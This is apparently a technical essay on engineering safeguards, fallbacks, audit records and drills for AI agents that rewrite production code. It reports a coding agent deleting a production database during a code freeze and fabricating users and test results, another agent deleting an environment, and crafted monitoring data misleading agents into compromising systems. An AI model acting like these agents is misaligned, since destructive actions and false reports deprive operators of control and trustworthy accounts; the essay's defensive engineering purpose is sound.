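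A test by Qin and colleagues suggests how much it matters to check, before accepting a new module, that recovery would still work with it. With this check, about 80 per cent of rollbacks in their simulated robot restored a safe, working state. Using recordings rather than a new run, they calculated that the figure would fall to 58 per cent without the check. Even with it, about one rollback in five failed. Problems such as noisy sensors and slow motors triggered the rollbacks, and the old module may have handled these no better than the new one.

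### Faults that both versions share

Suppose the agent's routine and the engineers' routine each fail 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 per cent of the time. If a share c of each version's failures has a common cause, and each version fails a fraction p of the time, the chance that both fail is roughly

c × p + ((1 − c) × p)²

If the versions share a tenth of their failures, this is 0.1 per cent plus 0.0081 per cent, or about 0.11 per cent, which is 11 times the figure for independent versions.

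| Share of failures in common | Both versions fail | Time per day | Chance that the fallback fails when it has to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 9 seconds | 1% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 17 seconds | 2% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 93 seconds | 11% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 7 minutes | 50% |

Better testing of the fallback helps only with faults it doesn't share with the new version. In the third row, even if the engineers removed all of those faults, both versions would still fail together 0.1 per cent of the time.

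A shared fault in the storage service could be very small. Suppose both routines rely on a helper that numbers each request and stores the number with the object, so that a low number means an object has gone unused for a long time. If the number has 32 bits, it returns to zero after about 4.3 billion requests, which takes 25 days at 2,000 a second. The most recently used objects then have the lowest numbers, and both routines throw them out first. A replay of one week's traffic contains only 1.2 billion requests, so it would never reach the fault. The monitor would switch to the fallback, but the hit rate would stay just as low.

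The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost on 4 June 1996 when its backup unit for measuring orientation and movement failed along with the main one. The two units had identical hardware and software, and the rocket's main computer was designed to switch to the second if the first failed. According to the Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), both stopped almost simultaneously, about 37 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

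The software in each unit had tried to convert a value related to horizontal movement into a whole number, and the conversion failed. Engineers had identified seven variables with this risk but protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They had judged the other three safe, including the one that failed. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. That is sensible for a random hardware fault, since the other unit is probably healthy, but a design fault affects both.

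Much of the software came from Ariane 4. The calculation that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but engineers had kept it because it worked well on the earlier rocket. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the units' specification. The full flight simulations used software stand-ins for the real units, so they could not reveal the fault. The Inquiry Board concluded that engineers should assume software is faulty until accepted methods show it is correct.

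Unlike Ariane's backup, which was a copy, the engineers' eviction routine is separate code. Separate code shares fewer faults, but it can still share some. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written by different people from the same requirements fail independently. As the engineer Jack Ganssle recounts, 27 programmers each wrote a version, and each version went through a million tests. Many versions failed on the same inputs, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

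Supporters of the method criticised the result. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* stresses that the experiment examined one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. A second version can still be worth having when some failures coincide. In the third row of the table, the fallback works in 89 per cent of the cases where the service needs it, so it would be a mistake to plan for 99 per cent.

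The question has become practical again because language models make it easy to produce extra versions. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started generating many versions from one specification. With three versions, a program can take a vote and accept any answer that at least two of them give. If each version fails 1 per cent of the time, and a tenth of those failures affect all three while the rest are independent, the vote still goes wrong about 0.12 per cent of the time. Versions from one model could easily share more than a tenth of their failures. The same problem would arise if an engineer used the agent's model to write the fallback.

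The storage engineers can measure the overlap by keeping the inputs that made the agent's routine fail and running the fallback on each of them. Out of 100 such failures, they would expect the fallback to fail on about one if the two failed independently, and on about 11 if a tenth of the failures had a common cause. This works only where failures are frequent enough to collect. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for extremely reliable systems. To be 95 per cent confident that two versions fail together less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about 3 billion hours (340,000 years) without a joint failure.

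Any fault that appears in both versions is a reason to check what they share, such as a library, a data field or a sentence in the specification. The engineers could give the fallback its own 64-bit request counter, though this would use more memory and add a second piece of code to maintain. They could also make errors less likely to stop the program. *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, from the European Space Agency, includes a rule that no sensor may stop sending its best available data. Similarly, a fallback that can't find when an object was last used could evict the object that arrived first instead of stopping.

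### A fallback that nobody has used for a year

Software that nobody runs still goes out of date, because other code changes around it. A colleague might change a time from seconds to milliseconds and update the agent's routine but not the fallback. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each week that some change breaks the fallback without anyone noticing. After a year without use, there is a 41 per cent chance that it is broken. If the engineers run the fallback every week and repair any fault at once, the chance never rises much above 1 per cent.

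Traffic changes too. If it grows by 2 per cent a month, it will use up the fallback's spare capacity of 500 requests a second in just over 11 months. The warning sign is a verification record whose date or load no longer matches the service. The release system can compare the record with the service every day and refuse new routines from the agent once traffic passes, say, 2,250 requests a second.

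These problems are part of a serious case against keeping a fallback at all. A fallback runs rarely, so engineers have little evidence that it works. When it does run, something else has already gone wrong, often at a busy time, and tests seldom reproduce that combination. The people who wrote the fallback may have left the company. A fault in it can stay hidden for years and then appear during an emergency, when it is hardest to diagnose.

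A fallback can also turn a small failure into a large one. Suppose the cache breaks, and the fallback reads every object from disk. The disks then receive 2,000 requests a second but can answer only 500. If the billing program uses the same disks, it stops as well. If the service had returned errors instead, billing would have continued and engineers would have had one fault to find. The code that switches to the fallback can also fail, and a monitor can trigger it when nothing is wrong.

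On this view, engineers should spend the effort on making the normal version more reliable. When it fails, the service should return an error quickly and let the customer's program handle it. If two versions are necessary, both should serve live requests all the time.

The last suggestion is also the best reply. The storage service can permanently send 1 per cent of its traffic through the engineers' routine, on a server with its own cache. If that routine's hit rate is 86 per cent and the agent's is 88, this adds about 35,000 disk reads a day, plus the cost of the server. But handling 20 requests a second doesn't prove that the fallback can handle 2,000, so the engineers also have to switch the whole service to it from time to time, first at a quiet hour and later at a busy one. The disks can cope with the extra reads. If the switch fails, customers will notice, but engineers will already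 be watching.

The advice to improve the normal version instead of keeping a fallback is weaker when an AI agent keeps replacing the normal version. Operators know a good deal about the reliability of a routine that has run for three years, and very little about that of last week's rewrite. The argument against fallbacks therefore holds against a version that sits unused or moves the load to something smaller, but not against a complete version that serves customers every day.

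### Overload that continues after the cause has gone

In the hang at 2,000 requests a second, 7,000 requests were waiting after 3.5 seconds, and the fallback cleared them in 14 seconds. That calculation was based on customers waiting as long as necessary for an answer. Suppose instead that their programs give up after two seconds, ignore any later answer, and send each request up to three times.

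By the end of the hang, the customers' programs have resent about 3,000 requests, which fills the queue to its limit of 10,000. The fallback handles 2,500 requests a second, so a new request waits four seconds. By then the customer's program has given up and sent the request again. Every request now arrives three times, so the service receives 6,000 a second. The queue stays full, and none of the fallback's answers arrives in time, even though it is working at full speed.

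Engineers call this a *metastable failure*. The hang started it, but the resent requests keep it going after the hang ends. The failure continues even if the cache's hit rate recovers to 86 per cent. The service can then handle about 3,570 requests a second, but a new request still waits 2.8 seconds. Switching back to the agent's routine may not help either, and a restart would make things worse by emptying the cache.

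An ordinary monitor might miss the problem, because the service completes 2,500 requests a second and reports no errors. The better measure is how many answers reach customers within two seconds. If that number falls towards zero while the disks are fully busy, the service is working on requests that nobody is waiting for.

The remedy is to stop doing that work. The service can record when each request arrived and discard it unread after two seconds. It can also use a shorter queue. If the queue holds only 4,000 requests, a new one waits at most 1.6 seconds, so its answer is still useful and the customer's program doesn't send the request again. However, the service then starts rejecting requests two seconds into a hang instead of three and a half. A long queue keeps this failure going, though it looks safer in the calculation that leaves out resent requests.

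Limiting how often customers' programs resend requests can help. If the programs could resend at most one request in ten, the service would receive 2,200 requests a second, which the fallback can handle. The engineers can offer customers a standard program with this limit built in, but they don't control which programs customers use, so they should still be ready to reject most new requests briefly, until the queue is short again.

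### Losing the fallback

An agent with broad permissions can also delete the old version, or the data that version needs. *Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025) discusses a project that SaaStr.AI ran on Replit, a platform for building software with AI. The coding agent reportedly deleted the production database during a code freeze, after a user repeated an instruction 11 times in capital letters. It also created 4,000 fictional users and false test results.

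Navneet and Chandra attribute the incident partly to how people had set up the project. The experimental agent had direct access to the live system and more permissions than it needed, and no person had to approve critical operations. The code freeze existed only as text in the agent's instructions, so nothing prevented the deletion. Their account is second-hand, but engineers can check their own systems for the causes it lists.

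The false test results can also hinder recovery. Engineers who rely on an agent's own reports may learn of a deletion only after the service has replaced the oldest backups with newer ones that lack the data. The monitor should count the stored objects itself and raise an alarm if the number drops sharply.

Returning to the old version can also fail because of where the fallback is stored. In the Amazon outage of December 2025, the agent reportedly chose to delete an environment and rebuild it. If the storage service kept the engineers' routine, its settings and the snapshots in the environment that the agent manages, a command like that would delete them all. A live second copy of the data would not help, because it repeats every deletion within seconds.

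The engineers therefore need a backup under a separate account, in storage that blocks all deletion and overwriting for a fixed period, such as 30 days. They can test this by placing a dummy backup there and trying to delete it with the agent's credentials. If the deletion succeeds, the backup offers no protection against the agent. The drawback is that nobody can free the storage before the period ends, even when the disks are nearly full.

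A backup also takes time to restore. At 500 megabytes a second, restoring 10 terabytes takes about five and a half hours. If the last backup is a day old, the service has lost up to 8.6 million writes. Copying the log of writes to the protected account every hour reduces the maximum loss to 360,000. The engineers should keep the fallback's code and the library versions it needs in that account too, because a restored database is little use without a program that can read it.

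## Running the safeguards and judging whether they work

Engineers can judge the safeguards properly only after an agent has been changing a live system for some time. *AllPath*, one of the few published accounts of such a period, covers a trading agent that revised its own rules between August and October 2026, at first with a person approving each change and later without that approval.

### AllPath with and without human approval

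AllPath trades US shares and options on a paper account, which follows real market prices but holds no real money. Each trading strategy is a file with four parts: the reason for the investment, the rules for buying and selling, an authorization level that determines whether the system may trade without asking, and a status that determines whether it monitors the strategy. A program with no AI regularly checks the rules against current prices. Each night, a language model reviews the day and may propose changes to the strategies. The nightly review has no tools for placing orders or approving anything.

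Every proposal must pass three gates, all of them ordinary code. The strategy file must still be identical to the one the agent worked from, so that a proposal can't overwrite a change made in the meantime. The version number must go up. The proposal may change only the reason and the rules. The other two fields are frozen, so the agent can't give itself permission to trade alone or stop a strategy from being monitored. A separate gate limits the size and number of orders.

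For two and a half weeks in August, the operator also had to approve each proposal. The nightly review made six proposals. The operator approved four and vetoed two, with a median delay of 8.8 hours. One approved change corrected a serious mistake. A strategy was supposed to stop buying a share once it reached 12 per cent of the account, but the limit was written as "12" while the system recorded holdings as fractions such as 0.2, so the limit never applied. Both vetoed proposals would have bought chip shares after their prices had risen. They passed every gate, but the operator thought the industry moved in cycles and preferred to wait for lower prices.

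The operator then let the nightly proposals take effect as soon as they passed the gates. Over the next five weeks, the system applied 56 proposals, each within about two minutes, and the gates rejected none. These changes added 19 rules. The operator removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days.

The removals don't prove that 11 rules were harmful. Four of the removals were of the same rule, which the agent had added to four strategies on one night, and the operator may have had other reasons for reorganising a strategy. But the count ended on 2 October, so the operator had less time to remove rules added in September, and the final share could be higher.

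Under the first arrangement, a typical proposal waited about nine hours for approval, while under the second, a rule that the operator later removed typically stayed in force for eight days. In the storage service, an unwanted eviction routine would handle about 1.4 billion requests in eight days. The nine-hour wait seems minor by comparison, as long as the current routine still works.

AllPath's gates check the form of a change, not its quality. For example, none of them tests the new rules on past prices, whereas the storage engineers' gates would test a routine on recorded traffic. The lack of rejections is therefore weak evidence of how a fuller verification procedure would perform.

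AllPath also has a loss limit. If the account falls more than a set fraction (say, 10 per cent) below its highest value, automatic changes stop and new proposals wait for approval until a person resets the limit. The limit never tripped, so nobody knows whether it would stop changes early enough. The storage engineers could similarly stop letting the agent release routines after two switches to the fallback in a month.

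### Faults that passed every gate

The most instructive faults in AllPath passed every gate, and the operator found them by hand. In one case, all four live strategies stayed in draft status for days. The system doesn't monitor drafts, so the rules meant to limit losses were inactive, yet every page showed the strategies as normal. Freezing the status field prevents the agent from switching monitoring off, but no gate checked whether the operator had switched it on.

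In another case, the broker's system reported success but returned no order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted and used up five one-time rules on trades that never happened. A third fault displayed the time of an order as the time of the trade, which misled the operator by 17 hours.

After these incidents, AllPath began marking unmonitored strategies on every page and showing when the monitoring program last ran. The storage engineers need the same information about their runtime monitor, because a page that shows only that the service is healthy looks the same whether the monitor is working or has been off for a week.

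This evidence comes from one system with one operator, who is also the paper's first author. The two periods ran one after the other, so the market changed along with the arrangement. A person might also approve changes more carefully, or more nervously, with real money at risk. With only six proposals in the first period, the true veto rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 70 per cent. The account shows that a person can stop changes that code gates allow, but not which arrangement is safer.

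### LinkedIn's separate fallback layer

LinkedIn's customer-support agent has been tested on far more people. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that rewrites the agent's instructions, usually once a week. The program scores many versions, then combines and alters the best ones. A version that breaks a business rule can't be chosen, however well it scores otherwise. New instructions must pass offline checks and a gradual release, and the system can restore the previous version if something goes wrong.

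A separate layer with fixed rules sits between customers and the agent. If the AI components fail or deteriorate, this layer can pass customers to human staff. LinkedIn can also redirect searches to a set of articles known to be safe. When bad content got into the search index, rebuilding the index would have taken hours, but redirecting searches reduced recovery to minutes.

In a two-week trial that assigned users at random, the new system raised the share of product and technical questions resolved without staff from 33.7 to 42.7 per cent. Customer satisfaction, response time and the number of moderation incidents did not get worse. The trial provides much stronger evidence of performance than AllPath does. But it compared the whole new system with the old agent, so it can't isolate the effect of the safeguards.

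Wang and colleagues do not report how many versions the checks rejected, how often LinkedIn restored an older version, or how often the fallback layer took over. An outsider can conclude that the service improved, but can't tell how reliable its fallback is.

The reported rate of unsupported claims, below 0.1 per cent, should also be treated with caution because it comes from repeated answers to 100 recorded conversations, and answers to the same conversation are not independent. To be 95 per cent confident of a rate that low, a tester would need about 3,000 independent answers with no unsupported claims.

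A better agent can also make a human fallback harder to run. If staff handle every question that the agent doesn't resolve, they normally receive 57.3 per cent of the questions under the new system. A complete failure of the agent would increase their work by 75 per cent, compared with 51 per cent under the old system. LinkedIn would need spare staff to cover this, just as the storage service needs spare disk capacity.

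### The record each change should leave

Outsiders can check claims about a system only if it keeps good records. AllPath publishes a daily journal, but the counts in the paper come from a private ledger. Tan requires a self-rewriting system to produce a *certificate*, a record that an ordinary code reviewer can audit. The certificate contains the difference between the old and new code, the verification results, the evidence that triggered the rewrite, and the fallback the system kept.

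A certificate for a new eviction routine might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Code difference | Old and new code, with a fingerprint of each. 84 lines changed, all in the eviction routine. |
| Trigger evidence | Hit rate down from 90% to 84% for six days. A simulation with full memory also gives 84%, so a memory fault is unlikely. The best of 200 settings reaches 86% on fresh traffic, against a required 88%. The theoretical maximum is 97%. |
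| Verification results | Candidate 31 since the agent started work. All static checks and tests passed. Replay of traffic recorded after the code was frozen: 89% hit rate, with no customer down by more than 0.3 points. Declared and measured memory: 16 bytes per object. Canary: 24 hours and 1.7 million requests, with a hit rate of 88.6% and no rise in failures. |
| Retained fallback | The engineers' routine, with its fingerprint. Capacity with a cache filled by the agent's routine: 2,500 requests a second. Last full switch: six days ago, in 3.4 seconds. |

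The trigger evidence lets a reader tell whether the service needed new code. If the entry listed only "weekly schedule" as the trigger, the system would count as weakly self-rewriting. The candidate number shows how much of the shared error budget the agent has used.

Tan's certificate does not include the name of a responsible person, but reviewers want one. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 119 of 200 respondents asked for information such as the reason for an AI-written change, which parts the AI wrote, and who would be responsible. The storage engineers could add the name of an engineer who can explain and maintain the routine, and the conditions under which any approval remains valid.

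The release system should write the certificate from the gates' results, because an agent that wrote it could leave out a failed test. It should also keep records of rejected candidates. Storing every log in full would be expensive, so *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing identifiers, fingerprints and labels, with pointers to the full material. An auditor can then fetch a replay result and confirm that nobody has altered it.

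A harmful change can have a complete certificate, because the certificate contains only what the gates measured. AllPath's inactive strategies, for example, could have had perfect records of every revision. So outsiders also need to see the safeguards in action.

### Drills and measures for an outsider

An auditor or a large customer could ask the storage company for five measures. The warning levels here are examples, and the company should agree on its own levels before anyone sees the results.

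| Measure | How to check it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults that the safeguards stop | Submit faulty routines without telling the reviewers | One gets approval for release |
| Result of a forced switch | Choose the time and watch | It takes more than 3.5 seconds, or the backlog keeps growing |
| Age of the last successful full switch | Read the monitor's log | More than 30 days |
| Approvals given without opening the evidence | Read the review page's log | More than 5 per cent |
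| Harm found after release | Compare incident records with certificates | Customers usually notice before the monitor does |

Planted faults test the reviewers as well as the gates. Similarly, airport baggage scanners sometimes add a fake weapon to the image of a real bag, then notify the screener that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take further training.

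Reviewers may need such tests because people often miss things they rarely see. In an artificial baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, lowering the share of bags that contained a target from 50 to 1 per cent raised the miss rate fourfold. Ten harmful changes among 1,000 would also be 1 per cent. A good detector helps by raising the share of harmful changes in the reviewers' queue, to about 15 per cent in the earlier example.

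It is less certain that planted faults make reviewers better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection of rare ones but also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not lead to more detections than having two people screen each image. Both studies used images, not code, so the storage engineers should use planted faults mainly to measure reviewers.

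In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short Python tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote code containing a hidden defect, which the researchers had planted. The code passed the visible checks, but participants had been warned that these covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79 per cent of the tasks where they did not, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers how confident they are is therefore a poor substitute for testing them with planted faults.

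The choice of faults strongly affects the result. In the same study, participants fixed 8 per cent of the hidden defects in one task and 75 per cent in another. A company that planted only easy faults would get excellent results, so the auditor should choose the faults and include some based on past incidents. Most participants were intermediate programmers working on unfamiliar tasks, so experienced engineers might do better on their own service.

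A catch rate estimated from a small number of planted faults is very uncertain. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test in which AI auditors found all 12 planted defects in the reviews they completed, but their true catch rate could still be as low as 76 per cent. If the storage engineers plant two faults a month and reviewers catch 14 of the 24 in a year, the reviewers' true catch rate could be anywhere from about 39 to 76 per cent.

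The test should measure what happened to the change rather than what the reviewer wrote about it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), the AI model Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches at its high effort setting, even though it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews.

### Forced switches and recovery drills

A forced switch tests the fallback, the monitor and the people around them together. Uber, the ride company, runs such drills between its two data-centre regions. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues, 2026) reports about 43 drills on the live service and more than 70 in a test environment. The live drills revealed problems that broad testing had missed, such as slower driver responses at certain airports.

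Uber also tests whether important services can run without less important ones. Before a new version of an important service goes beyond the canary, the system blocks its access to less important services for five minutes. If the new version fails, the system restores the old one. Over 45 days, this gate checked about 8,000 deployments a week and found three faults. Uber attributes the low number to earlier checks of the code. The storage engineers could use the same method to check whether a new routine has made the service depend on something the fallback lacks.

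In January 2026, Uber had to switch regions for about 17 hours. The extra computing capacity was ready in about eight minutes, and core-trip availability in the 100 largest cities stayed at 99.97 per cent. Few companies publish such a clear result from a real emergency. The emergency didn't test AI-written changes, though, and the result covers only services that store no data of their own, which are easier to move than the storage service.

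A drill at a quiet hour can make a fallback look better than it is. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a test of switching between AI providers mid-conversation, forces each failure at the most demanding moment, when the user asks a question that depends on earlier messages. It also uses a fixed plan, so that two systems face identical failures. The storage engineers could force a switch during the nightly job, while requests are waiting, and repeat the same drill after each major change.

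The people who recover the service need testing too. *Twelve Quick Tips for Managing IT Disasters in Small Research Software Teams* (2026) suggests having the newest team member follow the recovery checklist on a disposable copy of the system, without help. Each point where they get stuck reveals a gap in the instructions or the automation. The team should also compare the time taken with its target. If restoring a database takes four hours and the target is two, the team has to speed up recovery or change the target.

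The date of the last successful full switch is the easiest measure to publish, and an old date is a bad sign because unused fallbacks decay. *The Cloud's Cloudy Moment* (2013) discusses an Amazon outage in June 2012 in which backup power failed despite a correct setup, and points to a lack of regular testing. The storage company should reset the date only after switching the whole service within the time limit, not after a test on one spare server or a drill that engineers stopped halfway.

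### Approvals and harm after release

If a reviewer approves a routine without opening the replay results, the approval adds little protection. The review page can log whether the reviewer opened them. Leaving them unopened is a better sign of a cursory review than leaving no comments, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing wrong. Comments are also often absent; studies cited in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) found none on 64.7 per cent of proposed changes.

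Reviewers can also open a page without reading it, especially once they know the company is counting, so time spent is a useful second measure. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the difference may be repair time. They also spent a larger share of the time without typing when they succeeded, so counting clicks and keystrokes would miss much of the work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring what people detect, how well they intervene, the time and effort involved, and whether the system recovers.

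Counting the harm found after release covers everything the other measures miss. For each harmful routine, the storage company should record when it went live, who noticed the harm and when, and how many requests it affected. Recent releases will always look safer than they are, because some of their harm won't have been noticed yet. AllPath's operator typically took eight days to remove an unwanted rule, so a report on the past week's changes would have missed many removals. The storage company could wait two months before giving a final figure for a release.

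Any company can raise the share of changes that need no human review by loosening its rules, so the share should not count as a measure of safety. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* reports that relaxing the risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile raised the RADAR system's approval rate to 60.31 per cent. An outsider should always read the share alongside the harm that changes cause after release.

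### When people rarely take over

Good safeguards leave engineers with less practice at handling incidents. Suppose six engineers used to handle 240 incidents a year, or 40 each. If automation resolves 95 per cent of them, each engineer handles two a year, and those are likely to be the strangest and most urgent.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a paper on managing a large computer network, presents this shift as an advantage. Automation resolved familiar incidents about a hundred times faster than people did, and engineers could concentrate on new kinds of failure. Written procedures also preserved knowledge that only senior staff had previously held.

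*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that people need routine work to stay ready for difficult cases. Both views can be right for a while. Engineers who learned the system before automation can make good use of the time it frees, but their successors may never understand the system as well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also warns that some users may never develop the basic skills they need to intervene.

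In line with this concern, Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners in Python fixed 17 per cent of hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the result suggests that practice in using an agent doesn't replace the ability to write code. One person in the researchers' earlier interviews said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI".

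Switching the agent off does not restore lost skills. *AI Debris* (2026) points out that a company may then lack trained staff, unwritten knowledge and confidence in its own decisions. This weakens the storage service's fallback, because people have to maintain the engineers' routine and decide when the agent's routine may be used again.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests assigning some tasks to people for practice and reducing the AI's help as they improve. The storage engineers could handle one routine incident in ten themselves, write one improvement to the fallback each quarter without the agent, and run the service for three days a year with the agent switched off. This slows the work somewhat. The company can reduce the risk by choosing incidents that can wait and having an experienced colleague ready to step in. It should also record how long each engineer takes to diagnose a fault,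 since a steady rise would reveal a loss of skill before an emergency does.

### Protecting the safeguards from manipulation

The measures above mostly concern mistakes, but someone may also try to mislead the safeguards on purpose. Crafted traffic can steer the agent's code and also set off the escalation detector, as Tan warns.

The detector is vulnerable to manipulation because customers help produce the data it uses to monitor the service. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which crafted requests put misleading information into monitoring data, leading agents that managed computer systems to compromise those systems. Cleaning the data before the agents read it blocked these attacks without harming normal performance. As a related precaution, AllPath marks text from outside sources so that the model doesn't mistake it for instructions.

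To check whether one customer set off the regeneration trigger, the storage engineers can also replay the traffic without each large customer in turn. If the best setting reaches 86 per cent with everyone included but 89 per cent without one customer, that customer's traffic explains the shortfall. This doesn't prove an attack, since the nightly job would give the same result, but it is good reason to ask an engineer before rewriting anything. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists other warning signs, including differences between the events a program sent and those the monitoring system received, and unauthorised changes to the rules for measuring success.

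Limiting automatic rewrites also helps. If each trigger led to a new routine, an attacker who could set off the detector repeatedly would get more chances for a bad routine to pass the gates. The engineers could allow two automatic rewrites a month and require approval for any others.

Against a compromised agent, which could otherwise deploy harmful code, the main protection is to divide the powers needed to change the service:

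| Power | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Propose code | The agent |
| Record traffic and performance | Logging software that the agent cannot edit |
| Run the gates and write the certificate | The release system |
| Put a routine into service | The release system, if the code's fingerprint matches a complete certificate |
| Approve flagged changes and alter the agent's limits | Named engineers |
| Switch to the fallback | The runtime monitor or any engineer on duty |
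| Keep the records | A separate account that can add entries but not delete them |

Each holder needs its own account, and the agent must not have the passwords to the other accounts. Then an attacker who controls the agent can still propose a harmful routine but can't release it without passing the gates. Many developers seem to want a similar boundary. In *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a survey about the AI tools developers would like, respondents wanted AI to take over tedious operations work while people kept control of changes to live systems.

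AllPath's loss limit adds a useful rule that software may reduce the agent's authority at once, but only a person may restore it. A false alarm therefore slows the storage service somewhat, but an attacker who fools the monitor can't use it to give the agent more power.

The gates protect less well against attackers than against ordinary mistakes, because an attacker can search for faults the gates don't measure. Hidden tests and the canary reduce this risk. The release system also becomes a more attractive target, since whoever controls it can approve anything. The company should therefore require two engineers to approve any change to the release system, and have someone outside the team regularly compare the running code with the certificates.
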